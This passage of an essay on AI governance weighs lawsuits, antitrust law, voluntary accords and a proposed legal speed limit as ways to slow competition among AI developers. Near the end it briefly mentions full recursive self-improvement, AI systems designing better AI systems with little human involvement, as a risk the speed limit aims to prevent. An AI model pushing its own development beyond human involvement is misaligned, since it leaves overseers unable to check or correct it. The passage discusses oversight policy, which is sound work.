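In November, California sued OpenAI, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Customers have little reason to punish OpenAI for this kind of harm, since the victim was another company. Courts can also compel a developer to hand over documents, which neither the accord nor the Paris Call can do.

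Liability can make speed less profitable, but only if the company expects to pay for most of the harm. The homework tutor company would join a rival in checking only if it had to pay for more than three-quarters of the harm. If victims can claim full compensation but only half of them succeed, the company pays for half the harm on average and still rushes. Lawsuits also come too late to prevent irreparable harm, and a company can't fully compensate victims if the damage exceeds everything it owns. California's case is most likely to change behaviour if other developers think they could be next.

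### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

If each company is willing to slow down as long as the others do, the obvious solution is for them to agree to slow down together. American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky, because a court could treat an agreement to delay better chatbots much like an agreement to keep prices high.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Team Human, the campaign for a slowdown, sees such statements as a hopeful sign. The subscribers may well lose, because several executives saying similar things in public is not the same as a secret deal. But even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to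 discourage talks about a slowdown.

A good motive might not protect the companies. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence of its ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. AI companies would have to make a similar argument about speed. The Court replied that the law treats competition as good for customers, and that only Congress can decide otherwise.

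Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work needn't wait for one. They may both be right about different kinds of work. Companies can usually share a method for testing whether a model helps with bioweapons, since this doesn't restrict what anyone sells. A promise to train no larger model for six months carries much more legal risk, but would also do the most to slow the race. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

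A law requiring a slowdown would avoid much of the problem. Companies may lobby for one together, and when they obey it they are following the government's decision instead of an agreement among themselves.

### Which measures reach the race

Oversight can survive competition if it applies to rivals as well, if outsiders can tell when someone cheats, and if it reduces what a company gains by going faster. The last row of this table is a proposal.

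| Measure | Does it bind rivals? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it reduce the gain from speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause in releases | No | They can see releases, but not how the company uses models internally | No, and rivals may gain customers |
| White House accord | Six companies, morally | Independent auditors can | No |
| Paris Call | Ten companies, without Google or Meta | Only where companies allow tests | No |
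| White House review of releases | Companies that officials choose to review | Not without the unpublished framework | Yes, by delaying sales |
| California's suit | Not directly, but it warns them | Yes, through the courts | Perhaps, if damages are large |
| AI Act rules for high-risk uses | Everyone selling for those uses in the EU | Regulators can | Very little for the most capable models |
| A legal speed limit | Every developer in the country | Yes, with evaluators inside the companies | Yes |

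Amodei proposes a law of this last kind. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. It would also limit the speed of development to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with little human involvement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Anthropic has already begun working with evaluators inside the company. It also plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

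The evaluators make a speed limit believable, because outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not how much of its research AI is doing. Even good evaluators would cover only the countries that let them in. Amodei therefore wants the United States to seek an understanding with China on safety while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions might preserve the lead that makes an American slowdown feasible, but they also give China a reason to doubt that safety is the purpose.
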